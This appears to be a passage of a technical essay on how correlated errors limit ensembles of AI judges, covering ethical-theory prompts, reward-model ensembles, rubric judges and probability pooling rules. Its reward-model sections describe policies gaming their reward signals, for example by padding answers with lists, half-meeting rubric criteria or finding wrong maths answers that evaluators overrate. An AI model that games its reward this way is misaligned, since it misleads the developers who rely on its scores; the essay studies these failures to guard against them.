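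All three theories favoured the same action in 509 of the 680 dilemmas and split on the other 171. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have been unanimous in only about a third of the dilemmas, given how often each one chose the first action. An and Du publish the correlations between the verdicts, and the rates of disagreement follow from them:

| Theories | Correlation between verdicts | Verdicts differ |
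|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian and deontological | 0.54 | 23% |
| Utilitarian and virtue | 0.66 | 17% |
| Deontological and virtue | 0.73 | 11% |

These numbers look like Ji's, but they are correlations between *verdicts*, while Ji's are correlations between *errors*. Accurate independent witnesses also give similar verdicts. Suppose every dilemma has a right answer, which is equally often the first action or the second. Three theories with unrelated errors would produce exactly these correlations if they were right 85%, 89% and 97% of the time. But three prompts whose answers didn't track moral truth at all would produce the same correlations if those answers matched one hidden preference of Claude's in 85%, 89% and 97% of cases. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these is happening.

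If you are willing to assume that each dilemma has one right answer, the disagreements do tell you something. When two verdicts on a two-way choice differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose both prompts have an error rate of $p$ and they disagree in a fraction $d$ of cases. Then both are wrong in $p - d/2$ of cases, and the error correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{(p - d/2) - p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

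The average rate of disagreement between Claude's three theories was 16.8%. The error correlation then depends on how often you think each theory is wrong:

| Error rate of each theory | Average error correlation | Three theory prompts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 1.3 |

I suspect the error rate is at least 20%, since people disagreed about all these dilemmas. If so, the three prompts count as at most about one and a half independent sources. But this figure depends on the error rate I assumed, and someone who thinks Claude is nearly always right about hard dilemmas can consistently believe that its errors are almost independent.

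Separate models seem to disagree more. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models judged 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the first round, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 66% of posts, while each pair that included Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on about 53%. These rates aren't directly comparable with An and Du's, because the forum has more than two standard verdicts, which makes agreement harder. But even without theory prompts, the models differed in how often they cleared the poster. GPT-4.1 did so in about 80% of cases, and the other two in a little over half.

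### Is it really the theory that answers?

A model may give different verdicts under two prompts without applying either theory properly. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 versions of the trolley problem under ten instructions, including several ethical theories and a default with no theory. The models pulled the lever in 82% of cases as utilitarians, 80% as virtue ethicists, 63% as deontologists and 66% with no theory, so the deontological prompt hardly changed how often they intervened.

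The deontological prompt also led to the most contradictions between the model's answers and its explanations, at 14% of cases compared with 5% for utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues describe cases where the model cites a rule against harming innocent people in its explanation, but its answer follows the consequences when the stakes are high. In those cases, the answer labelled deontological may reflect the same judgement as the utilitarian one.

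Virtue ethics behaved almost like utilitarianism in this experiment, but in An and Du's it was closest to deontology. The two experiments used different models, prompts and dilemmas. The correlation between two theory prompts therefore depends on the setup, and a designer shouldn't assume that a correlation measured in one system holds in another.

Part of *MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models reason within a given ethical theory. Experts in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 150 scenarios, each under one of five theories. The models did better with Kantian deontology and Bentham's version of utilitarianism than with some of the other theories. If a model reasons well under one theory and badly under another, its answers under the second may reflect its ordinary judgement instead, which would make its answers to the different prompts more alike.

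#### Can training separate the theories?

Training a separate copy of a model for each theory might produce more distinct judges. An and Du tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They rewarded it for choosing the action that Claude had chosen under a given theory, and for using words typical of that theory. For both training and testing, they kept only dilemmas on which Claude had chosen different actions under different theories. They then tested each copy on 50 new dilemmas without naming a theory, and scored how closely its choices matched each of the three theories. The three scores add up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66. The virtue ethics score didn't rise above its starting value of 0.59.

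Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, got a similar result with another method. They trained copies of Mistral 7B on responses that a larger model had revised to fit a consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical or "subordinate" set of principles. The subordinate set calls for deferring to humans. Each copy then tended to endorse ethical beliefs that matched its principles, even when its safety training examples covered only one kind of harmful request. Some sets of principles generalized better than others.

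So training can make models favour different actions and principles, but it may not make their factual mistakes less related. In both experiments, every copy started as the same model, and a single larger model supplied the ethical examples. If Claude misunderstood a dilemma under all three theories, An and Du's training would reward each copy for repeating the misunderstanding.

### What counts as an error?

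You can only measure an error correlation if you know which answers are wrong. Ji could check whether the evidence supported a claim, but nobody can look up whether it is right to kill the wounded soldier. If a utilitarian and a deontologist disagree about it, both may have applied their theories correctly.

Marking the utilitarian and deontological answers against a single list of correct verdicts would count every disagreement as an error by one of them, which lowers the correlation between their errors. The prompts would then look more independent just because the two theories differ, even if the model misread every scene in the same way for both.

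There are several possible substitutes for an answer key:

- *Human votes* are easy to collect, but they measure how conventional an answer is. The annotators could share a moral mistake.
- *Easy moral cases*, on which almost everyone agrees, provide a more credible key. But models may make few errors on them, and those errors may not resemble the ones they make on hard cases.
- *Factual questions about the scene* often have definite answers, such as whether a move in AMULED's milk world wakes a baby. They capture only one source of error.
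- *A separate key for each theory* marks the deontological prompt by what a competent deontologist would conclude, and the utilitarian prompt by what a competent utilitarian would.

The last of these seems the most useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide which theory is true, and the answers to two prompts can differ without either being wrong. You can then ask whether the model tends to misapply utilitarianism in the same cases where it misapplies deontology.

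It would take a lot of work to produce, because deontologists disagree with one another too. *MoReBench*'s criteria are a good start, but they grade the reasoning more than the verdict. On a sample of its general dilemmas, good arguments for opposite conclusions scored almost equally, as intended.

Having another language model write the answer key would hide the errors you want to find, though it would be cheaper. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of the weaker ones, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

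### Four parts of an error

Once each theory has its own key, you can divide a prompt's error into parts. Suppose the model rates an action on a numerical scale, and the error is the difference between its rating and the one in the key. For one model, the error under theory $t$ in scenario $s$ with wording $w$ is

$$e_{tsw} = F_s + L_s + T_{ts} + N_{tsw}.$$

- $F_s$ comes from the model's *reading of the facts*, such as overlooking a cyclist.
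- $L_s$ comes from the model's own *moral leaning*, which affects its answer whatever theory it is meant to apply.
- $T_{ts}$ is *specific to the theory*, such as misunderstanding what Kant says about promises.
- $N_{tsw}$ is *noise* that changes with the wording or from one run to the next.

The first two parts have no $t$ in them, so they are the same for every theory prompt. If the four parts vary independently, and the last two are unrelated between prompts, the error correlation is

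$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(F) + \text{Var}(L)}{\text{Var}(F) + \text{Var}(L) + \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(N)}.$$

This is a simplification, because one misreading can affect two theories differently. Suppose the woman with the heart pills has a doctor's note saying she should stop taking them, and the home-care robot's model overlooks it. Given the utilitarian prompt, the model might wrongly recommend stirring the pills into her soup, but given the deontological prompt it would still recommend respecting her refusal and be right by luck. In such cases, using different theories does protect against a shared factual error.

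Some evidence suggests that models have their own leanings. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models labelled the ethical framework behind their own judgements. At least 75% of the labels were utilitarian or deontological, but Gemini 3 Flash leaned most towards utilitarianism and GPT-5.5 most towards deontology. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence in trolley-style choices varied more across 32 open models than across kinds of choice, such as young against old or many against few. A model that is overconfident about everything would be overconfident under all five theory prompts.

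A leaning that shifts every answer by the same amount wouldn't affect the correlation, so you would have to look for it in the average error.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026, *Incoherent by Design?*) tested for noise by varying the wording while keeping the theory and the scenario fixed. They looked for logical contradictions between three small models' answers. On average, 25% of the pairs of deontological answers and 22% of the pairs of utilitarian answers conflicted. In a scenario about lying to a mother with dementia, 78% of the deontological pairs conflicted.

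That probably overstates the noise. In one deontological version of the dementia question, lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and in another, telling her the truth neglects a duty to protect her. These give the model different reasons, so answering them differently isn't necessarily inconsistent. There were also only four scenarios.

The size of each part matters because each has a different remedy. Suppose the variances are 0.3 for facts, 0.2 for leaning, 0.3 for theory and 0.2 for noise. The error correlation is then 0.5. If you average five theory prompts, the two shared parts remain in full and the other two shrink to a fifth, so the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. Here is how different changes would affect it:

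| Change | Error correlation | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average over enough wordings to remove the noise | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Give the model a correct list of the relevant facts | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Removing the noise takes many more calls and barely reduces the variance. It also raises the correlation between errors, because the remaining error is mostly shared, so a lower correlation isn't always better. Correcting the facts halves the variance in this example, without adding a theory or model.

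### An experiment to separate them

Nobody knows the variances for theory prompts, but you could estimate them with a *crossed design*, in which every model answers every scenario under every theory and in every wording. Ten models, five theories, 200 scenarios and four wordings would require 40,000 answers. At Lambert's price of under a cent per judgement, that would cost less than $400, not counting pay for the philosophers who write the answer keys.

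Existing experiments each include part of this design. Ding and colleagues tested every combination of their models, theories and scenarios, but collected only one answer for each, so they couldn't separate an effect of the theory in a particular scenario from noise. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) repeated 32 dilemmas ten times and used a statistical model to separate each language model's utilitarian leaning from the differences between dilemmas, but didn't assign the models different theories in those baseline runs. Nokhiz and colleagues varied the wording but had too few scenarios to estimate a correlation well.

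In the full design, each part comes from a different comparison:

| Compare answers with the same... | ...but a different... | To estimate |
|---|---|---|
| model, theory and scenario | wording | noise |
| model and scenario | theory | errors shared by one model's theory prompts |
| theory and scenario | model | errors shared across models |
| model, theory, scenario and wording | description, with or without a checked list of facts | errors from misreading the facts |

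Comparing answers across theories can't distinguish errors caused by misreading the facts from errors caused by a moral leaning, because both affect all of one model's answers to a scenario. The design therefore needs the list of facts. If the shared errors mostly disappear when the model gets the list, they came from misreading the scenario. If they remain, the model's moral leaning is the more likely cause, although a list can always omit something relevant.

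The comparison across models matters because nearly all of them may share some errors. If every model underestimates harm to animals in the same scenarios, adding models won't reveal the error, and only the philosophers' answer keys can. Kohli found an error correlation of 0.39 between models, which suggests that the shared part of the error could be large.

The answer keys would have errors of their own, so at least two specialists in each theory should judge every scenario separately. Their answers would also provide a baseline. If a human utilitarian and a human deontologist, working separately, were both wrong about the same case half as often as one model's answers to the two prompts were, the difference would show how much independence the designer loses by asking one model.

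Two hundred scenarios should be enough to distinguish an error correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.6, because the uncertainty in each estimate would be roughly 0.07 either way. Five theory prompts would be worth 2.3 independent sources at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.5 at 0.6.

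## Do ensembles of reward models escape the problem?

A shared error in a judge's opinions does more damage when you train a system on them than when you only ask for them, because training steers the system towards whatever the judge overrates. Chatbot developers ran into this problem with ordinary reward models, which needn't involve any ethical theory. One of their remedies is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models, but it helps only against mistakes that the members don't share.

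### Why trainers combine several scores

Suppose a reward model gives slightly too many points to answers that contain a list. A policy trained on its scores tries many answers and produces more and more lists, whether or not they help, because answers with lists score higher. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. True quality often improves with the score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising.

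The same thing can happen without any training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. When n is large, the chosen answer often has a higher score than it deserves.

An ensemble should help if the members overrate different answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores:

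- **Mean:** take the average score.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score, so that one sceptical member is enough to hold an answer back.
- **Disagreement penalty:** take the average and subtract $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

### Shared and private errors

Write the score that member $j$ gives to answer $a$ as

$$s_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a).$$

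Here $q$ is the answer's true value, $c$ is the error that all members share, and $u_j$ is member $j$'s private error. If these errors are unrelated to one another, the error of the average over $J$ members has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding members shrinks only the private part of the error. If the shared and private parts each have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for a single member and 1.2 for the average of five, and it stays above 1 however many members you add.

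The variance matters because the policy searches for high scores. Suppose a system picks the best-scoring of 100 equally good answers, and all the errors follow normal distributions. The last column shows how much the ensemble overrates the winner on average:

| Members | Error variance | Overrating of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 2.57 |
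| No limit | 1 | 2.51 |

If the system searches 1,000 answers instead of 100, it loses the benefit of the four extra members, because the five-member ensemble then overrates the winner by 3.55, as much as one member did with 100 answers.

A shared error does this harm only if it varies from answer to answer. If every model in the ensemble adds two points to every answer's score, the ranking doesn't change.

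### Why a disagreement penalty misses shared errors

Since $c$ is the same for every member, it drops out when you compare their scores with one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the expected variance of the scores within an ensemble is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

For five members with a private variance of 1, this is 0.8, whether the shared error is zero or enormous. So the worst case and the disagreement penalty both guard against private errors only. Here is how the three rules, with $\lambda = 0.5$, score three answers:

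| Answer | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value 1, no errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True value 0, one of five members overrates it by 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| True value 0, all five members overrate it by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty both reject the answer that only one member overrated, which the mean would have ranked above the good answer. None of the rules rejects the answer that every member overrated. A policy trained under the penalty therefore learns to avoid answers on which the members' scores differ, but it can still score well with bad answers that all the members overrate.

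If all five members give high scores to lists, lists may really be helpful or all five may be wrong, and the scores are the same in either case. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the members' scores alone can identify the error they share.

### The founding experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to match roughly how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. The members differed only in their random seed, which set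 the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the true reward by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Using the worst-case score or penalizing disagreement prevented reward hacking entirely, but using the mean score didn't when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent reward hacking, and that large a penalty reduced performance. Going from four members to five made little difference in most cases.

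These results suggested that near-copies were different enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by varying how much the members had in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The five members of a *fine-tune ensemble* share one pretrained model, while those of a *pretrain ensemble* each come from a different one.

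All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed under optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

For the largest members, on a task of summarising Reddit posts, this is how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised model:

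| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

So the more the members differed, the more the ensemble helped. But a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons decided which summary won, so it may have shared some of the members' mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

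Even the pretrain ensembles shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so no way of combining their scores could have helped much.

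Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because optimisation moves the policy far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement between members indicates uncertainty fairly well near the data but poorly far from it. Eisenstein and colleagues are more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues, perhaps because their labels came from people, whose preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than another reward model's.

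### What newer work has added

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as you add reward models from the same training process to an ensemble, the resulting policy approaches one trained on their long-run average score. That average is the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but if the models share a bias, the ensemble converges on a policy trained to satisfy that bias.

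They also show that the harm depends strongly on how freely the policy can move. In the formula used earlier for AMULED's best policy, a shared error that overrates an answer by $c$ multiplies the odds of choosing it by $e^{c/\lambda_{KL}}$. AMULED's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its penalty weight, $\lambda_{KL}$, is 2.5, so for a single decision this factor is at most 1.5, but it could reach 55 if $\lambda_{KL}$ were 0.25. AMULED's heavy penalty therefore gives some protection against errors shared by its prompts, and a designer who lowered the penalty to strengthen the signal would lose that protection.

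Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on the same pretrained model share an error that matters for ethics. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, freedom and fairness higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love, relationships and care higher.

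Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human comparisons. Training narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close it. Five Llama-based models in an ensemble would all share Llama's leaning, so they wouldn't disagree about it. Similarly, a designer who asks Gemma for a care verdict and a justice verdict might get two answers that both lean towards care, though one-word answers are only weak evidence about how a model judges whole situations.

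Mixing different models should help more than changing seeds, but it doesn't remove the problem. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than a single model typically achieved, although 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using the lowest of the five scores, or penalising disagreement between the models, did not do measurably better than the plain average, but the model writing the answers was so weak that small differences would be hard to detect.

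In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve maths problems using rewards from several evaluator models. Its accuracy improved at first, and the combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. After long training, however, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator, because the model had found wrong answers that the evaluators, as a group, scored highly.

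### One model with many principles

Theory prompts resemble an ensemble whose members share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The best-known early system of this kind is *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgements about harmful answers with a language model's. For each comparison, the model received two answers and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, many of them quite similar. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. A reward model then learned from all the labels.

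This procedure amounts to averaging, so agreement among the principles doesn't make the reward model more confident, as it would in AMULED.

When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, the probabilities in its labels were usually near 0% or 100%. The researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60% than by leaving them alone or limiting them to between 20% and 80%. AMULED's prompts also ask for reasoning first, but its fifth power makes the probabilities more extreme.

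*Constitutional AI* reports an impression that using many principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one, but gives no measurement of this. In a separate stage, where the model revised its own answers, the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were, though extra principles made them more varied. The principles also didn't prevent reward hacking. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

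Extra principles may be more useful for covering different problems than for confirming one another's verdicts. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how much a model could learn from a single general principle. They found that detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

#### Do the scores really differ?

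We can check this by having a model score the same answer on several criteria, as Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* with correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If those were error correlations, the five criteria would be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent ones.

But they are correlations between scores, and a good answer is often both correct and complete. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate real quality from the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences every individual score. He had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and measured the correlations that remained after accounting for how good each essay was. The models did show a halo effect, but there was no convincing evidence that it was stronger than in trained human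 graders. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

AMULED's separate calls should therefore reduce the effect, but they can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a model's grades more stable without making them more accurate.

#### Training against a long checklist

Many developers now train on *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met. Twenty criteria might be harder for a policy to exploit than one overall score.

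Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and science questions. One of their judges was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that voices AMULED's theories. At regular intervals, they used three stronger models from different companies to check the criteria that the judge said the policy had newly satisfied. In the medical training with GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of these criteria early on and 65% by the end. With a much better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

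The judges made the same few kinds of mistakes throughout. For example, they often accepted an answer that mentioned only one of two required facts. The better judge made far fewer mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A policy that learns to give half of what a criterion requires can do so on many criteria at once, so a long checklist doesn't provide many separate defences.

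A better judge also can't correct for something missing from the rubric. After training with the better judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models that graded without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Similarly, five ethical theories could all approve of an action because none of their prompts mentions what is wrong with it.

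### Different weights or different instructions?

The options form a rough scale according to what varies between the scorers:

| What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Written principle | All the weights |
| Output layer | The rest of the network |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained model and the human comparisons |
| Pretraining seed | The model's design, the source of its text and the human comparisons |

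More variation within an ensemble doesn't always help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers, and the two approaches performed about equally well. Separate fine-tuning may add little when all the reward models start from the same pretrained model.

Theory prompts look like the worst option on this scale, but they vary the question being answered, from a utilitarian one to a deontological one, while models trained with different seeds all learn to predict the same human preferences. Changing the theory can therefore change the answers far more than changing the seed does, and it can reveal a consideration that every member of an ordinary ensemble would miss.

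It also changes what disagreement means. For theory $t$, the score becomes

$$s_t(a) = q_t(a) + c(a) + u_t(a),$$

where $q_t$ is the score that a competent follower of the theory would give. The true values now differ too, so the prompts can disagree even if the model makes no mistakes. A disagreement penalty would then push the system towards uncontroversial actions, and the worst-case rule would favour actions that no theory strongly opposes. Those may be reasonable compromises, but neither rule protects against $c$.

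For example, if the home-care robot's model overlooks the doctor's note about the heart pills, the answers to all five prompts might favour asking the woman's daughter to persuade her to take them. All five answers would be wrong, but there would be no disagreement to penalise.

### Checking against an outside reference

You can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, so you need something else to compare them with. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, so a growing gap is a sign of reward hacking. But the stronger judge can be fooled too. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The stronger judge used to check these policies also overrated their answers, which won 89.6% of comparisons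 on a creative writing test.

An imperfect reference can also make an ensemble appear to share an error when it doesn't. If the reference underrates an answer, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that two references can correct for this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. When they compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

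For theory prompts, a program like the one suggested for AMULED's milk world could provide the reference for the facts, since there is no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini. Checking the moral part of the verdict would still require the specialists' answer keys.

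## Which combination rules still work when sources are dependent?

Sources still share some errors when a designer varies the prompts, models or random seeds, so the designer needs a combination rule that allows for dependence. The safest of these rules give up the extra confidence that independent evidence would justify. Others keep some of it, but the designer has to measure how dependent the sources are.

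### Averaging the probabilities

The *linear pool* is the weighted average

$$P(a) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(a), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Copies do it no harm, and it is the right rule for rival hypotheses if the weights are credences.

Averaging is underconfident when the sources are witnesses, even if each witness is well calibrated. When Ann and Ben both saw the crash and agreed, the average stayed at 80%, although the right answer was 94%. When two such witnesses disagree, the average correctly gives 50%, which does not offset the underconfidence when they agree. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averages with positive weights have this fault in general.

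One remedy it discusses is the *beta-transformed linear pool*, which passes the average through an adjustable curve. You fit the curve to past cases with known outcomes, and it can push the average towards 0 or 1, or back towards the middle. AMULED's fifth power also pushes the average towards 0 or 1, but nobody fitted the exponent of 5 to outcomes.

Averaging doesn't correct overconfidence either. If the experts are overconfident and similar, their pooled forecast may stay overconfident, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). For example, if five prompts each give 99% to actions that are right 80% of the time, their average is also 99%.

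### Averaging the log-odds

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities, but with exponents that sum to 1:

$$P(a) \propto \prod_i p_i(a)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

When a question has two possible answers, logarithmic pooling is the same as averaging the log-odds. Five copies of a report, each raised to the power 1/5, multiply to give the original report, so the rule is idempotent.

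The logarithmic pool also counts new evidence only once when every source receives it. Suppose you give five prompts the same extra fact, and it triples the odds of an action under each. The logarithmic pool then triples the combined odds, while the product of experts multiplies them by 3⁵, or 243.

The logarithmic pool and the plain average differ most when a source reports a very low probability. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert assigns an outcome 0.1% and another assigns it 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, while the plain average gives about 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. This is reasonable when a doctor assigns a low probability after seeing a negative test, but less so when a language model wrote "0.0" because it had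 not evaluated the action.

The logarithmic pool still rules out any action that one prompt scores at zero. In the home-care robot example, where each prompt's top action got zero from the other, the pool again gives 100% to locking the door. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 lowers that to 14%, which is worse than the 5% from the product of experts, because the smaller exponents reduce the differences between actions. A designer who uses this pool still has to decide what replaces each zero.

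### An exponent set by the correlation

The logarithmic pool gives each of $n$ reports an exponent of $1/n$, and the product of experts gives each an exponent of 1. If the sources are partly dependent, the right exponent should lie between these values, and you can calculate it in a simple case.

Suppose there are two possible answers, $A$ and not $A$. Let $\ell_i$ be source $i$'s log-likelihood ratio, the amount its report adds to the log-odds of $A$. Assume that $\ell_i$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ if $A$ is true and $-m$ if $A$ is false, and with variance $v$ in both cases. Assume also that any two of these ratios have correlation $\rho$, conditional on whether $A$ is true.

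For one source, the evidence in $\ell_i$ works out as $2m\ell_i/v$. This has to equal $\ell_i$ itself, or the source would be misstating its own strength, so $v = 2m$. For all $n$ sources together, the evidence is

$$\log\frac{P(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n \mid A)}{P(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n \mid \neg A)} = 2m\,\mathbf{1}^\top V^{-1}\boldsymbol{\ell},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $V$ is the covariance matrix, with $v$ on the diagonal and $\rho v$ everywhere else. Every row of $V$ adds up to $v[1+(n-1)\rho]$, so $V^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is $\mathbf{1}$ divided by that number. Since $2m = v$, the evidence becomes

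$$\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Dividing log-likelihood ratios by a number is the same as giving each report an exponent. With $P_0(a)$ as the prior, the rule is

$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)^{1-nw} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The $n$ exponents add up to $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$, which is the effective number of sources. At $\rho = 0$ the rule is the Bayesian product for independent evidence, and at $\rho = 1$ it is the logarithmic pool with equal weights.

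*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form in which each source has its own exponent. It proves that this form is the correct way to combine posteriors when each source measures a linear function of the unknown quantity with normally distributed noise.

Here is what the common exponent does to five reports of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), starting from a uniform prior:

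| Correlation | Each exponent | First answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The 0.92 is AMULED's result for these numbers. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the increase from 0.50.

These figures assume that each pair of the three answers overlaps equally. The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between the strengths of the reports, which can differ from the correlation in whether their verdicts are right or wrong. The approximation can still be close. In the example where Ben had a 50% chance of repeating Ann, it gives odds of 6.3 to 1, while the exact odds are 6 to 1.

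With a uniform prior, a common exponent changes the confidence but never the winner. It therefore can't repair the example in which three copies of a 70% report outvoted two independent reports of 30%. That requires separate exponents. For equally informative sources with correlation matrix $R$, the same derivation gives

$$\mathbf{w} = R^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

If the first three sources have correlation $r$ with one another and none with the other two, each of the three gets an exponent of $1/(1+2r)$ and each of the other two gets 1. The answer that the first three favour then wins only if $r$ is below 0.25. At $r = 0.9$ it gets 31%, close to the 30% it should get when the three are exact copies.

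This rule requires more measurement because it uses the correlation between each pair of sources, and five sources have ten pairs. Some exponents can be negative, for instance when a weak source shares most of its errors with a strong one. Subtracting the weak source's report then cancels part of the shared error, but could add a new error if the correlation is poorly estimated.

### The cautious rule

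Denœux's cautious rule is for reports that leave some belief on "don't know". The simplest kind of report puts a mass of $1-w$ on one set of answers $A$ and $w$ on "don't know". When two reports support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies their values of $w$, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one:

$$w_{12}(A) = \min\{w_1(A),\, w_2(A)\}.$$

Suppose three reports each put 0.6 on the same answer and 0.4 on "don't know". Dempster's rule leaves 0.4³, or 0.064, on "don't know" and raises the answer to 0.936. The cautious rule leaves 0.4 on "don't know" and keeps the answer at 0.6. For more complicated reports, you break each one into simple reports, take the smallest "don't know" value for each set of answers, and combine the results with Dempster's rule.

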